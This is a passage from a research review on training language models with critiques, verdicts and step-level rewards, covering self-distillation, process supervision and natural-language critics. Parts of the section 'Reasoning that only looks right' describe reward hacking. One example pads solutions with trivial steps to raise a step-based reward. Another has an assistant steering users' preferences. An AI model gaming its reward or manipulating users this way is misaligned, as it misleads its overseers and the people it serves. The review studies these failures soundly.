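Adhinarta and colleagues also estimated the direction in which the weights would have to move to raise the reward on new problems, then compared it with the direction of each method's update. The cosine similarity between the two is positive when a small step along the update would help and negative when it would hurt. For Qwen3-8B on programming, it was 0.12 for rewards alone and −0.17 for SDPO. For the larger Qwen model, the SDPO figure was too close to zero to tell whether a step would help.

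They also tested a related method, on-policy self-distillation (OPSD), in which the teacher reads a reference solution to a mathematics problem. Qwen3-8B averaged 63.1% on three competitions before training and 65.0% after it. It averaged 65.1% when the teacher instead read the solution to a different problem, and 65.3% when the teacher read no solution. The content of the solution therefore contributed nothing measurable to the gain. The same control would be just as useful for critiques. If a model improves as much when the teacher reads critiques of unrelated answers, the improvement doesn't come from what the critic wrote.

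### How self-distillation can damage reasoning

Kim and colleagues attribute much of the harm to models expressing less hesitation in their answers. They gave a model 100 difficult mathematics problems, with and without a full solution in the prompt. Without the solution, it got 30% right, and its answers averaged 13,054 tokens, including about 180 uses of words such as "wait", "maybe" and "check". With the solution, it got 98% right, and its answers averaged 1,873 tokens, with about nine uses of these words.

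A teacher model that has the solution can reason without hesitating. A student trained to match it also stops hesitating, but because it doesn't have the solution, it stops checking for and correcting its own mistakes. When Kim and colleagues trained this model with SDPO, showing the teacher full solutions, its accuracy on the AIME fell by about 40% of its original value. Training on rewards instead raised accuracy slightly, from 54.7% to 56.0%. Showing the teacher a shorter solution, without the exploratory reasoning, made the drop smaller but did not eliminate it.

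They tested this explanation by training on rewards while penalising ten common words of hesitation. Performance fell again, though by less than with SDPO. The drop may have been smaller because the list misses some of the ways a model expresses doubt, or because some of SDPO's harm has another cause.

*DemoPSD* (2026) describes one such cause. The teacher's probabilities depend on information that the student doesn't have, so the student can never match them completely. It can get closer by memorising which solution belongs to which question, but that doesn't help with new questions. This explanation fits the programming result, where SDPO helped only with problems from the training set. It also fits Kim and colleagues' finding that SDPO learned quickly from up to 128 mathematics problems but fell behind training on rewards alone with 512.

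Most of this evidence comes from teachers that read solutions, and how far it applies to critiques is less clear. In *One Symptom, Three Levers*, a review of self-distillation for mathematics, Robert and Qader (2026) borrow a rule from robotics that extra information is safe to give a teacher if the student could work it out from what the student will have later. By this rule, the comment that two percentages have different bases should be fairly safe, because the student can see the bases in the question. They place error feedback among the safest kinds of information and cite an experiment in which a critique that rewrote only the wrong steps beat a full solution by about five points.

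Robert and Qader rank a bare final answer as the most dangerous, but the evidence conflicts, and they acknowledge that their ranking has only partial support. *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance* (2026) cites research in which a full solution did more harm than the final answer to models that reason at length.

RLTF-SD may avoid some of these problems because it rewards revisions for being correct and its prompt tells the model to write a fresh solution that doesn't mention the critique. But its revisions can still leave out the searching that a first attempt needs, and Adhinarta and colleagues tested only SDPO and OPSD. The best evidence for RLTF-SD so far is that models trained with it on one collection of mathematics problems scored two to four points higher on another, MATH500, than models trained with rewards alone.

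## Task-level critique: verdicts, corrections and explanations

Task-level critiques of the same answer can differ greatly in how much information they give the model. Information theory gives a rough way to measure this. A message that identifies one of $N$ equally likely possibilities carries $\log_2 N$ bits. A verdict has two possible values, so it carries at most one bit. A comment that identifies the faulty step among 16 equally likely ones carries four bits.

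Most verdicts carry less than one bit, because the result is partly predictable. If the model is right with probability $p$, the average verdict carries

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits, which reaches its maximum of one when $p$ is one half. The untrained model of Song and colleagues solved 5.8% of the Knights and Knaves puzzles, so a verdict on one of them carried about 0.32 bits. On the grid puzzles, where it succeeded one time in a thousand, a verdict carried about 0.01 bits. Verdicts are therefore least informative on the problems that a model nearly always fails.

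Feedback that carries more bits isn't always more useful. Answers to AIME problems are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so the right answer can carry almost ten bits, more than twice the four bits needed to locate one faulty step among 16. But the answer doesn't show the model how to solve the problem. In a strict sense, a correct critique of a mathematics answer carries no information, because a perfect reasoner could work out the answer from the question alone. A critique helps a real model by saving it work that it can't do reliably. If step 7 uses the wrong formula and the model doesn't know the right one, a comment that step 7 is wrong will probably lead to a different mistake.

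SDPO works less well on very small models. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* describes a mixed update, with a weight of 0.9 on the reward and 0.1 on the feedback. The mixture beat pure SDPO on a model with 0.6 billion parameters but did slightly worse than pure SDPO on stronger models.

### Replacing the critique with a verdict

Song and colleagues tested how much the words of a critique matter by replacing each comment from their large critic with "Your previous answer was correct" or "Your previous answer was incorrect". They tried this on Knights and Knaves and on competition mathematics, using both RLTF-SD and ordinary reinforcement learning on pairs of attempts. Full critiques generally led to higher accuracy than verdicts alone on both first and second attempts.

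The exception was first attempts at Knights and Knaves after ordinary reinforcement learning, where critiques and verdicts gave about the same accuracy. With that method, the critic's wording has little influence on first attempts. A developer who used only this method to compare critiques with verdicts might wrongly conclude that explanations don't help.

### Problems that a trained model kept failing

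Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing LLM Reasoning with Natural Language and Numerical Feedback*, compared three kinds of critique on the same failed answers. They first trained Qwen2.5-7B-Base, a model with seven billion parameters, on 4,000 mathematics problems using rewards alone. The trained model still failed all four of its attempts at 29% of these problems. It then revised each failed attempt after reading one of the following:

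- a verdict, "The generated solution is incorrect";
- the same verdict with the true answer, such as 7/25;
- a step-by-step evaluation by GPT-4o, a larger model from OpenAI.

One of the evaluations covers the model's solution to a problem about a sphere that just fits inside a cone. It goes through the solution in seven steps, confirming the step that sets two areas equal and criticizing the equation that relates the sphere to the cone. It also names the formula the model should have used and gives the correct answer.

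The researchers repeated the experiment with two other models. The table shows the share of failed problems that each model solved in at least one revision.

| Critique | Qwen2.5-7B-Base | Qwen3-8B-Base | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict | 7.1% | 11.2% | 8.7% |
| Verdict and true answer | 6.9% | 12.2% | 10.7% |
| Step-by-step evaluation | 55.4% | 67.0% | 20.0% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that even a verdict helps a little. But they did not measure fresh attempts without a critique, so the gain they attribute to verdicts may come only from trying again.

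The results for the true answer are more surprising. The scoring checked only the final answer, so a model could have succeeded by copying it from the prompt, yet it rarely did. Perhaps the models gave more weight to their own reasoning than to the answer they were given. The paper's mathematical analysis, which builds on work by Xu and colleagues, gives another reason why an answer might be of little use. A final answer doesn't show which step went wrong, so the number of solutions to search still grows exponentially with the number of steps.

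Qwen3-8B gained the least from the evaluations. It had failed only 3.75% of the problems, or about 150, and these were probably very hard. GPT-4o may not have been able to solve many of them either, and it produced usable evaluations for only half of the failed attempts.

Huang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Bootstrapping Exploration with Group-Level Natural Language Feedback in Reinforcement Learning*, ran a similar test on 500 mathematics problems that Qwen3-8B had failed four times. None of its 2,000 revisions was correct after a verdict, compared with 17% after a written critique from a model with 235 billion parameters. Models usually solve a few such problems by luck, so the zero is odd and the true gap may be somewhat smaller.

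### From better revisions to better first attempts

Critique-GRPO, the training method of Zhang and colleagues, uses these revisions to improve first attempts. The model makes seven attempts at a problem. If all of them fail, it revises them using critiques, and the software adds one revision to the group, a correct one if possible. The update treats this revision as an answer to the original question, with no critique in the prompt. The table shows first-attempt accuracy, averaged over eight tests of mathematics, science and general knowledge.

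| Training | Qwen2.5-7B-Base | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.0 | 53.2 |
| Rewards alone (better of two versions) | 42.7 | 64.5 |
| Critique-GRPO with verdicts | 44.6 | 66.0 |
| Critique-GRPO with verdicts and true answers | 45.3 | 66.3 |
| Critique-GRPO with step-by-step evaluations | 47.1 | 68.3 |

Step-by-step evaluations did best again in training, but they beat verdicts by only 2.5 points, even though they had helped Qwen2.5-7B-Base solve about eight times as many failed problems as verdicts did. One reason is that the critiques affect training only when all seven attempts at a problem fail. On every other problem, the three versions of the method learn from the same rewards.

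Even the 2.5-point advantage is uncertain. Two of the eight tests have only 30 and 40 problems, and the evaluations led to five more correct answers than the verdicts on these two tests. Without those tests, the advantage shrinks to 0.9 points for Qwen2.5-7B-Base and 1.7 for Qwen3-8B.

Verdicts improved on rewards even though a verdict in the prompt adds no information to training, since the reward already indicates whether each answer is right. The improvement must come from the extra attempt or from other changes to the update. Zhang and colleagues added the parts of their method one at a time, using step-by-step evaluations. Including a randomly chosen revision raised the average by 0.6 points, and preferring correct revisions raised it by another 0.7. Giving extra weight to tokens to which the model assigned low probability raised it by 3.1.

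The training method also mattered more than the kind of critique. Simply fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B-Base on correct revisions written after step-by-step evaluations produced an average score of 35.2, well below that of the model trained on rewards alone. Lengthening the evaluations from about 700 to 2,100 tokens lowered the average from 47.1 to 46.0, though a difference this small could be due to chance.

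*MulFeRL* compares verdicts with explanations using a different method. GPT-4o comments only when all eight attempts at a problem fail. It is instructed to quote the first mistake in the reasoning and suggest how to fix it, without revealing the answer or writing out a full solution. Qwen2.5-7B-Base averaged 51.7 when the researchers trained and tested it with these critiques, and 43.1 when they used verdicts instead. But the model could revise its answers during both tests, so the gap reflects both what it had learned in training and the feedback it received during the test.

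In the same paper, the model trained on full critiques averaged 46.3 with no help during the test, three points higher than the verdict-trained model averaged after a verdict and a second try. For Qwen3-4B, a model with four billion parameters, the gap was four points. Unless the second try lowered the verdict-trained models' scores, the explanations must have improved first attempts.

The researchers also reran Critique-GRPO and found that first attempts after training on full critiques were about as accurate as second attempts after training on verdicts. For Qwen2.5-7B-Base, Critique-GRPO's advantage over the better version of reward-only training was 2.8 points, compared with 4.4 in the original paper.

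### Error messages and correct solutions

In programming, a tool can supply the critique. For example, an error message might report a division by zero on line 73 and the input that caused it. This shows where the program failed but not how to fix it. A correct program from another of the model's attempts shows one way to solve the problem, without identifying the mistake in the failed attempt. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* compares these two kinds of feedback. The table shows the accuracy of the teacher (the copy of the model that reads the feedback) and of the student after 60 training steps.

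| What the teacher reads | Teacher before training | Student after training |
|---|---|---|
| Program output | 32.5% | 39.9% |
| A correct solution | 42.4% | 42.6% |
| Both | 42.5% | 48.3% |
| Both, and the failed attempt | 39.3% | 44.5% |

Before training, the program output barely improved the answers of a teacher that could also read correct solutions, but it raised the student's final accuracy by nearly six points. This is probably because a correct solution is available only for problems the model has already solved, while output is available for every attempt. Testing only whether the output improved the teacher's answers would have missed most of its value for training.

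Including the failed attempt made the results worse and seems to have made the teacher more likely to repeat it. The teacher's new programs gave the same output as the failed one 30% of the time, up from 10%. All these figures come from the model's training problems.

### Feedback from several failed attempts

Huang and colleagues ask whether a model can also learn from its other mistakes on the same problem. Their method, GOLF, puts all the failed attempts at a problem into one prompt, with a critique of each, and has the model write a better answer. If none of the original attempts succeeded, a correct revision replaces one of them before the training update. Adding revisions even when an original attempt had succeeded worked less well.

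One experiment had Qwen3-8B revise its answers to the 500 problems it had failed four times, using different sources of feedback. When the model read only its other failed attempts, it solved 18.8% of the problems in at least one of four revisions. It solved 27.6% with a written critique and 30.4% with both. The failed attempts contain no outside knowledge, but they may show the model which approaches to avoid or provide correct steps that it can combine. They added little to a critique, raising the share of correct revisions only from 17.0% to 17.6%.

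The researchers also removed each source during training. The table shows how far average performance fell.

| Task | Without other attempts | Without critiques |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended chat and writing | 12.2% | 18.9% |
| Mathematics | 6.6% | 4.9% |
| Following precise instructions | 2.0% | 3.6% |

For chat and writing, a language model described the strengths and weaknesses of an answer. For precise instructions, a program reported which requirement the answer had missed, for instance by stating how many different words it contained and how many it needed. For mathematics, the critique gave only the correct answer. Removing critiques did more damage than removing other attempts on chat, writing and precise instructions, where the critiques explained what was wrong, but less damage on mathematics. This is only weak evidence that the explanations made the difference, because the tasks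 differ in other ways too and language models graded the chat and writing.

Further evidence comes from Huang and colleagues, who also ran Critique-GRPO on mathematics, apparently with true answers as the critiques. Qwen3-8B averaged 57.0% on three competitions after this training, compared with 57.2% after training on rewards alone.

GOLF also rewards the model for good revisions, which improved its ability to use feedback. In one test, Llama-3.1-8B revised its answers using a checklist and passed only if the revision met every item. Its average pass rate was 32% before training, 43% after training on rewards alone and 57% after GOLF. A model's ability to use an explanation thus depends partly on its training, as well as its size.

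### Does the critique teach or only demonstrate?

Some critiques in the experiment by Song and colleagues contained the answer. Such a critique could help by showing the model what was wrong with its reasoning, or just by giving it a solution to repeat. If the solution alone explains the benefit, the developer could train on solutions directly, without critiques.

Zhang and colleagues found that the final answer alone had little effect, which suggests that something else makes step-by-step evaluations useful. But the evaluation of the sphere problem also described the correct method, which is close to a demonstration.

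*MulFeRL* provides a better control, since its critic is not allowed to reveal the answer or a full solution. The paper compares training with critiques to training on GPT-4o's own outputs, spending about the same amount of money on GPT-4o for each. Qwen2.5-7B-Base averaged 46.3 with critiques, 44.1 with GPT-4o's outputs and 40.0 with rewards alone. Imitating GPT-4o therefore achieved about two-thirds of the gain from critiques, and the result was similar for Qwen3-4B. The remaining third may not be due to the critiques, because equal spending doesn't guarantee equal numbers of training examples and the two methods also update the model differently.

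Another approach is to use a critic no stronger than the model being trained. When an untrained copy of Qwen3-4B wrote the critiques in *MulFeRL*, the trained model averaged 65.6, compared with 68.4 with GPT-4o as the critic and 61.3 with rewards alone. About 60% of the gain therefore did not require a stronger model. The difference was even smaller in Zhang and colleagues' experiments, where Qwen3-8B averaged 68.1 with its own critiques and 68.3 with GPT-4o's. A model's critiques of its own work can still contain solutions, but only ones it could already produce.

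None of these experiments changes only the text that the model reads before it revises. An experiment that did could compare a critique of the model's answer, a correct solution with no comment on the mistake, and a critique of a different wrong answer to the same question. The third contains much of the same information about the problem but nothing about the model's mistake. If it improved first attempts as much as the critique of the model's own answer, the model would be learning from what the critic revealed about the solution.

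The test problems also matter. A model that has learned only the solution will get the price question right, but one that has learned why its reasoning failed should also get the wage question right.

### Comparison with the prediction and with people

These experiments mostly support the prediction that explanations improve first attempts more than verdicts do. Song and colleagues found an exception, but it is consistent with the prediction, which applies only when the training method keeps the content of the critique. In mathematics the advantage seems to be a few points at most, and part of it may come from solutions in the critiques. The suggested check of whether an explanation improves a revision can show that a model is able to use a critique, but the programming results show that it is a poor guide to how much the model will gain from training on that critique.

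In the 2015 analysis of computer-based feedback, people also gained most from explanations and other elaborated feedback, less from correct answers and almost nothing from verdicts. This order can be compared with the models' results, but the effect sizes can't be compared with the models' accuracies. An effect size depends on how widely learners' scores vary, and the models in the comparison groups were already learning from right-or-wrong rewards.

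The order is the same for people and models, but correct answers seem to help people considerably more than verdicts, while for models the two were nearly equal. The tests may explain this difference. When a test asks for the same facts again, the correct answer is what a pupil needs to remember. The models had to solve new problems, where an old answer helps little. In people, too, explanations had their greatest advantage when the learning went beyond remembering facts.

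## Process-level critique: comments on steps and methods

Researchers use the term "process feedback" for at least three different things. Suppose the model writes out its solution to the price question:

1. A price of 100 rises by 20% to 120.
2. A 20% cut takes off 20, which leaves 100.
3. The net change is zero.

| Kind of process feedback | Example |
|---|---|
| A score for each step | 1, 0, 0 |
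| A written comment on a step | "Step 2 takes 20% of the old price. The cut applies to 120, so it takes off 24." |
| Advice on method | "Before you combine percentages, note which base each one applies to." |

Step scores only locate a mistake, while comments on steps also explain it. Advice about method leaves the model to find the mistake but applies to other problems too. Most research has studied step scores, and its results don't necessarily hold for comments or advice.

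### Better answers or sounder reasoning?

Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) published the first thorough comparison of feedback on steps and feedback on outcomes, *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*. They trained a 70-billion-parameter model on school mathematics problems. They based outcome feedback only on the final answer, and process feedback on either solutions written by people or people's judgements of each step in the model's solutions.

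They measured final-answer error, the share of problems with a wrong final answer, and trace error, the share of correctly answered problems with at least one wrong step. In one example of trace error, the model correctly worked out that a man uses 12 face masks every two days, but its reasoning included the statement "there are 2 days in a day".

Each system wrote 96 solutions to a problem and then chose one, either by taking the most common answer or by using a checker, a second model trained to recognise correct solutions.

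| Training of the model | How it chose a solution | Final-answer error | Trace error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own solutions with correct answers | Most common answer | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Solutions written by people | Most common answer | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Its own solutions with correct answers | Checker trained on outcomes | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Solutions written by people | Checker trained on outcomes | 14.8% | 4.4% |
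| Solutions written by people | Checker trained on steps | 14.1% | 3.5% |

Process feedback made the reasoning sounder but hardly changed the final answers. The trace error rates are rough estimates, because people checked only 200 solutions per system and often disagreed. The 19.8% trace error rate would be 7.9% if an error counted only when both raters found it, and 31.7% if one rater was enough.

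Training the checker on steps instead of outcomes made little difference to either measure. A checker trained only on final answers seems to have learned to check steps anyway. Its judgements matched people's judgements of the steps 85% of the time, but matched the outcome labels it was trained on only 77%. Uesato and colleagues suggest that recognising a sound step is easier for a model than working out the final answer internally, but warn that this may not hold outside mathematics.

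Later accounts often describe these findings imprecisely. Tayal and colleagues cite the study as evidence that supervising steps works substantially better than supervising outcomes, and Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) cite it similarly in *ScalePRM*. That description fits a study published a year after the one they cite much better.

### Choosing among solutions

In that later study, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, collected about 800,000 human labels for steps in 75,000 solutions to harder, competition-style problems. They trained a checker to estimate the probability $p_i$ that step $i$ is correct, and scored a whole solution by multiplying these probabilities:

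$$\text{score} = p_1 \times p_2 \times \cdots \times p_n$$

If the checker gave the three steps of the price solution probabilities of 0.99, 0.10 and 0.90, the solution's score would be their product, about 0.09, so one doubtful step is enough to give a solution a low score. When the checker chose among many solutions to each problem, its choice was correct for 78.2% of 500 test problems. On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, its choice was correct for 72.9%, compared with 63.8% for a checker trained on outcomes.

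Those two checkers learned from different sets of solutions, so Lightman and colleagues also ran a fairer comparison. They trained smaller checkers on identical solutions, which the large checker labeled. Step labels still worked better, whatever the amount of data. The researchers think their results appear to conflict with those of Uesato and colleagues because that team had far fewer step labels. In the smaller experiments, a little process feedback worked about as well as a lot of outcome feedback.

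Lightman and colleagues chose not to train the model that wrote the solutions, so its first-attempt performance stayed the same while their checker got better at choosing among its answers. The experiment shows that step labels are good for training critics, but it didn't test whether they also help train policies.

### Reasoning models without step feedback

Developers of reasoning models, which write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, soon showed that a policy can improve greatly without step feedback. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a model trained with rewards only for correct final answers and the required format. Its accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The model also began to check and reconsider its work without being rewarded for doing so.

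DeepSeek avoided trained checkers of either kind for reasoning tasks because it had observed that models can learn to exploit them in large-scale training. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), the first version of the report gave two further reasons against step scores. It is hard to define a step in general reasoning, and hard to judge whether an intermediate step is correct.

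But correct answers can rest on bad reasoning. *DeepSeekMath-V2*, by another DeepSeek team (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025), reported that models trained on final answers often wrote invalid proofs and accepted proofs with obvious flaws. A proof also has no final number to compare with an answer key. The team therefore trained a critic to list the problems in a proof and score it 0, 0.5 or 1, then used the scores to train a model to write proofs.

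They also rewarded the model for judging its own proofs accurately. Leaving out the requirement for a correct format, the reward was

$$R = 0.76\,R_{\text{proof}} + 0.24\,R_{\text{self-assessment}}$$

A model that can't fix a flaw therefore gets a higher reward for admitting it than for claiming that the proof is sound, which teaches the model something close to self-regulation. With many rounds of checking and revision, the model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. Shao and colleagues did not test how much the written critiques contributed to this result.

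### Checkers that explain their judgements

Since 2025, many researchers have trained checkers to write out their reasoning before they judge a step. *Process Reward Models That Think* (2025) describes one that beat checkers that only give scores, while using 1% of the step labels that Lightman and colleagues collected.

A developer can also produce step labels without human judgement. In *StepWiser*, Xiong, Zhao and colleagues (2025) had the model finish a solution several times from the same point and counted how often it reached the right answer. Suppose four out of ten continuations reach "minus 4%" after step 1 of the price solution, and none do after step 2. The success rate has fallen from 40% to zero, so step 2 gets a bad label.

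Under a simpler rule, a step would count as good if any continuation from it succeeds. But that rule doesn't distinguish a step that raises the success rate from 10% to 50% from one that lowers it from 60% to 55%, so Xiong and colleagues also tried rules that compare the success rates before and after the step. All these rules measure whether a step helps this particular model reach the answer, which is not quite the same as whether the step is correct.

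A checker may not need step labels to learn to judge steps. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a checker that reasons in writing and is rewarded only for judging the final outcome correctly, and reports that this also improves its judgements of steps. This fits the earlier finding that a checker trained on outcomes learned to check steps.

Rahman and colleagues tested whether a checker's explanations make it more useful for training a policy. They trained one checker to label each step and another to label each step and explain the label, then used each checker to reward a seven-billion-parameter model.

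| Reward | Average accuracy on six mathematics tests |
|---|---|
| None (before reinforcement learning) | 34.5% |
| Agreement with the answer key | 43.9% |
| Checker that labels steps | 44.1% |
| Checker that explains its labels | 47.4% |

The explaining checker did best on all six tests, although it led by only one problem on the two smallest. It may have beaten the answer key because it can reject a correct answer that rests on faulty steps. The model being trained never received the explanations, and its reward for each solution was the checker's final yes or no. The experiment therefore shows that writing explanations can make a critic's score more useful, but it did not test whether the explanations themselves would help the model being trained.

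The explaining checker was also slightly worse at finding the first error on a standard benchmark, scoring 65.7 against 67.5, so a developer who chose a critic by that benchmark alone would have picked the wrong one.

### Reasoning that only looks right

There are good arguments for rewarding steps as well as outcomes. Lightman and colleagues argue that rewarding steps is safer because it directly rewards reasoning that people endorse. In an example from Uesato and colleagues, an assistant trained to maximise users' overall satisfaction might learn to steer them towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. If people instead judge each action on its merits, the assistant gains nothing from changing what they will want later.

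The main danger is a form of critic-pleasing in which a model learns to write reasoning that only looks right. *VeriGate* (2026) warns that models trained directly on step scores can exploit a checker's systematic errors without reasoning any better. Penalising a model for what it writes in its reasoning can also make that reasoning less informative.

One of the rewards that Rahman and colleagues tried shows how this could happen even with an accurate checker:

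$$r = 0.4\,\frac{k}{n} + 0.6\,y$$

Here $k$ of the solution's $n$ steps are correct, and $y$ is 1 if the checker accepts the whole solution and 0 otherwise. A rejected solution with two correct steps out of three gets a reward of about 0.27. If the model adds seven trivial but correct steps, nine of the ten steps are correct and the reward rises to 0.36, although the mistake is still there.

A developer can reduce this danger by rewarding good reasoning only when the result passes an independent check. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes one such method for programming, Posterior GRPO, which gives a wrong program no credit for a persuasive explanation. The method needs a reliable test of the result, and it can't guarantee that the explanation of a correct program is sound. Uesato and colleagues also caution that a model's written reasoning may not reflect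 how it reached its answer.

### A critic that predicts what will happen next

*Natural Language Actor-Critic* (Hong, Liu and colleagues, 2025) keeps the critic's words, which step scores discard. The method is for agents that take many actions before they learn whether they have succeeded.

One of their examples is a customer service agent in an online shop whose rules let the agent modify an order only once. A customer wants to make a couple of exchanges, and the agent is about to submit the first. The critic predicts that this change will go through but a later request to change another item will fail, and explains that the agent has not allowed for further changes. The agent instead asks first whether the customer wants to change anything else.

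In ordinary actor-critic training, the critic predicts a number, the total reward that will follow an action. It learns by comparing its prediction with what it predicts one step later:

$$Q(s_t, a_t) \;\leftarrow\; r_t + \gamma\, Q(s_{t+1}, a_{t+1})$$

Here $s_t$ is the situation, $a_t$ the action, $r_t$ the immediate reward, and $\gamma$ a number that gives later rewards less weight. The critic can learn from a single step without waiting for the task to end, because it uses its next prediction as an estimate of the remaining rewards.

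Hong and colleagues do the same thing in words. Training has four stages, and a single language model plays every role, with different prompts:

1. **Act.** The agent takes an action and sees the result, such as a reply from the customer or a message from the shop's database.
2. **Train the critic.** The model reads this result and describes what will probably happen from there. It then combines the result and the description into one short account, with more emphasis on what happened immediately. The critic learns to write this account from the situation and action alone, before it has seen the result.
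3. **Revise.** The critic predicts what will follow an action, says whether the action was the best choice and, if not, explains how to improve it. The model reads this critique and rewrites the action.
4. **Train the policy.** An update makes the revised action $a^r_t$ more likely without the critique:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \pi_\theta(a^r_t \mid s_t)$$

As the second stage repeats, information about how tasks end spreads back to earlier actions. If a second change often fails, the critic learns to predict the failure just after the first change, and later to predict it before the first change.

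The fourth stage uses the imitation method for revised answers, but without a filter. The reward affects the policy only through the critic's predictions, so the model learns to imitate a revision even when the critic is wrong and the revision is worse. Hong and colleagues prove that the method eventually finds the best policy, but only under strong assumptions, including that every revision is at least as good as the original action.

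They tested it on customer service and on Twenty Questions, where the agent has to guess a hidden object. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed by models with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters.

| Training | Twenty Questions, 7B | Shop, 7B | Airline, 7B | Twenty Questions, 32B | Shop, 32B | Airline, 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards alone (better of two methods) | 18.4 | 32 | 14 | 25.6 | 52 | 41 |
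| Written critic, used only to choose among actions | 24.2 | 29 | 19 | 31.4 | 51 | 36 |
| Natural Language Actor-Critic | 26.0 | 42 | 22 | 32.1 | 56 | 43 |

The method beat training on rewards in every column, but its lead in customer service was only two to four points for the larger model. With 500 test tasks of each kind, chance could explain a two-point gap. On mathematics, the larger model scored 72.7% with this method and 73.4% with the better of the two reward methods. A mathematics problem has only one action, the complete answer, so the critic has no later events to predict.

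The middle row helps explain where the gains come from. In that version, the critic's judgements determined which of several actions the model learned to imitate, but the model didn't use the critique to write a better action. On shop tasks, this version did no better than training on rewards, but on Twenty Questions it achieved most of the gain. Using the critique to revise an action therefore seems to matter most in customer service, where the model might rarely try a good alternative by itself.

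The written critic succeeded even though it predicted outcomes less accurately than a critic trained to predict a number. When Hong and colleagues had another model turn the written critiques into probabilities of success, these explained 33% of the variation in results on shop tasks, while the numerical critic's predictions explained 41%. But the written critic could also tell the agent what to do differently.

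### Does advice on method transfer to new problems?

The second prediction was that comments on method would help more than corrections with unfamiliar types of problem. In the customer service experiment, Hong and colleagues trained the agents only on shop tasks and also tested them on airline bookings. The smaller model completed 22% of the airline tasks after training on critiques, compared with 14% after training on rewards, while the larger model gained only two points. Some of what the agents learned from critiques carried over to the new tasks. But the critiques mixed predictions, corrections and advice, and no group received corrections alone, so the experiment doesn't show whether comments on method transfer better than corrections.

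Evidence on the other kinds of process feedback doesn't settle the question either. When Uesato and colleagues tested their models on algebra problems from a different collection, every model got between 60% and 70% of them wrong, with no clear difference between process and outcome feedback. The checker that Lightman and colleagues trained on step labels kept its advantage on new exams, but it was choosing among solutions. Neither study gave the model advice in words.

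Advice on method is more common in systems that don't update the model's weights. Tayal and colleagues describe ExpeL, which compares an agent's successes and failures, extracts general lessons and saves them for later tasks. They warn that a bad lesson can spread mistakes to those tasks.

A direct test would train three copies of a model by the same method, using the same set of failed answers. One copy would be trained on corrections of the faulty step, another on advice about method that doesn't reveal the correction, and a third on generic advice to check the work. The test would then compare their first attempts at new percentage problems and at less similar ones, such as a rectangle that becomes 20% longer and 20% narrower. An untrained fourth copy, given the advice in every prompt, would help show whether training was worth the effort.

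The result could depend on the training method. A model that learns by imitating revised answers will learn the same thing from the correction and the advice if both lead to a bare "minus 4%".

No experiment described here makes this comparison, so the second prediction remains untested. Models trained on many problems with only right-or-wrong rewards have developed useful methods that nobody described to them, which gives some reason to doubt the prediction.

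## Critiques that are wrong or ignored, and how critics are trained

A wrong critique can turn a right answer into a wrong one. Suppose the model correctly answers "minus 4%" to the price question, the critic replies that a rise and a fall of the same size cancel out, and the model switches to "zero". A correct critique can also have no effect, as when the model answers "zero", the critic explains that the two changes multiply, and the model answers "zero" again. It is hard to prevent both failures at once, because a model that ignores most comments to avoid being misled will also ignore correct ones.

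### The break-even point

Let $a$ be the model's current accuracy, $r$ the share of its wrong answers that critique repairs, and $s$ the share of its right answers that critique spoils. Critique raises accuracy only if it repairs more answers than it spoils:

$$r(1-a) > s\,a$$

Suppose $a$ is 0.8 and $r$ is 0.4. Of 100 answers, 20 are wrong, and critique repairs 8 of them. The other 80 are right, and spoiling 8 of those would cancel the gain, so critique helps only if $s$ is below 0.1. If accuracy rises to 0.95 and $r$ stays the same, the limit on $s$ falls to about 0.02. The same critic can therefore help a model early in training and harm it later.

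*Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2025) shows how narrow the margin can be. A model solved 77.8% of a set of basic programming tasks unaided, then revised each program after a comment from GPT-4o. The revisions fixed about 17% of the wrong programs and broke only 5.4% of the right ones, but that exceeded the 4.9% limit on $s$, and accuracy fell to 77.5%. A drop that small could be chance, but after five rounds of comments accuracy was down to 74.6%.

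### An accurate critic that does harm

Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, tested the same condition on agents. A small critic predicted whether each agent would fail. When the predicted chance of failure was above 60%, the software either added a warning to the agent's prompt or undid its last action and let it try again. The warnings came during a task and did not train the agent, so the experiment is evidence about the trade-off but not about training.

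The critic predicted failure well, rating a failed run as riskier than a successful one about 94% of the time. Yet on questions that require combining facts from several documents, its interventions never improved the agents' results. Qwen3-8B lost between two and seven percentage points, GLM-4.7 lost up to four, and MiniMax-M2.1 fell from 64% to between 35% and 39%.

Interventions did help a little on simulated household tasks, which the agents usually failed. In a pilot with 50 tasks, Qwen3-8B failed 89% of the time. Interventions rescued about 12% of its failures and disrupted about 56% of its successes. With these rates, intervening pays only if the agent fails more than

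$$\frac{s}{r+s} = \frac{0.56}{0.12+0.56} \approx 82\%$$

of the time. The agent's failure rate was above this threshold, and in the full test of 202 tasks the best version of the warnings raised its success rate from 5.8% to 8.6%. The pilot had few successes to disrupt, so the 56% is a rough estimate. It probably also includes some tasks that would have gone differently on a second run without any warning.

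A better predictor would not have changed much. Vasudev and colleagues estimate that intervening only in runs that were going to fail would have gained four to eight points on the document questions. Letting the agent finish two runs and picking the better one would have gained seven to eleven.

Replacing the standard warning with an explanation written for the situation did not reliably make the warnings less harmful. Qwen3-8B's success rate rose from 49.7% to 54.0%, still below the 57.0% it reached with no warnings, and MiniMax-M2.1's fell from 36.7% to 24.7%. Nearly all the harm came from interventions in the first two steps, when the agent was often already on course for the right answer.

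### How often a critic can be wrong

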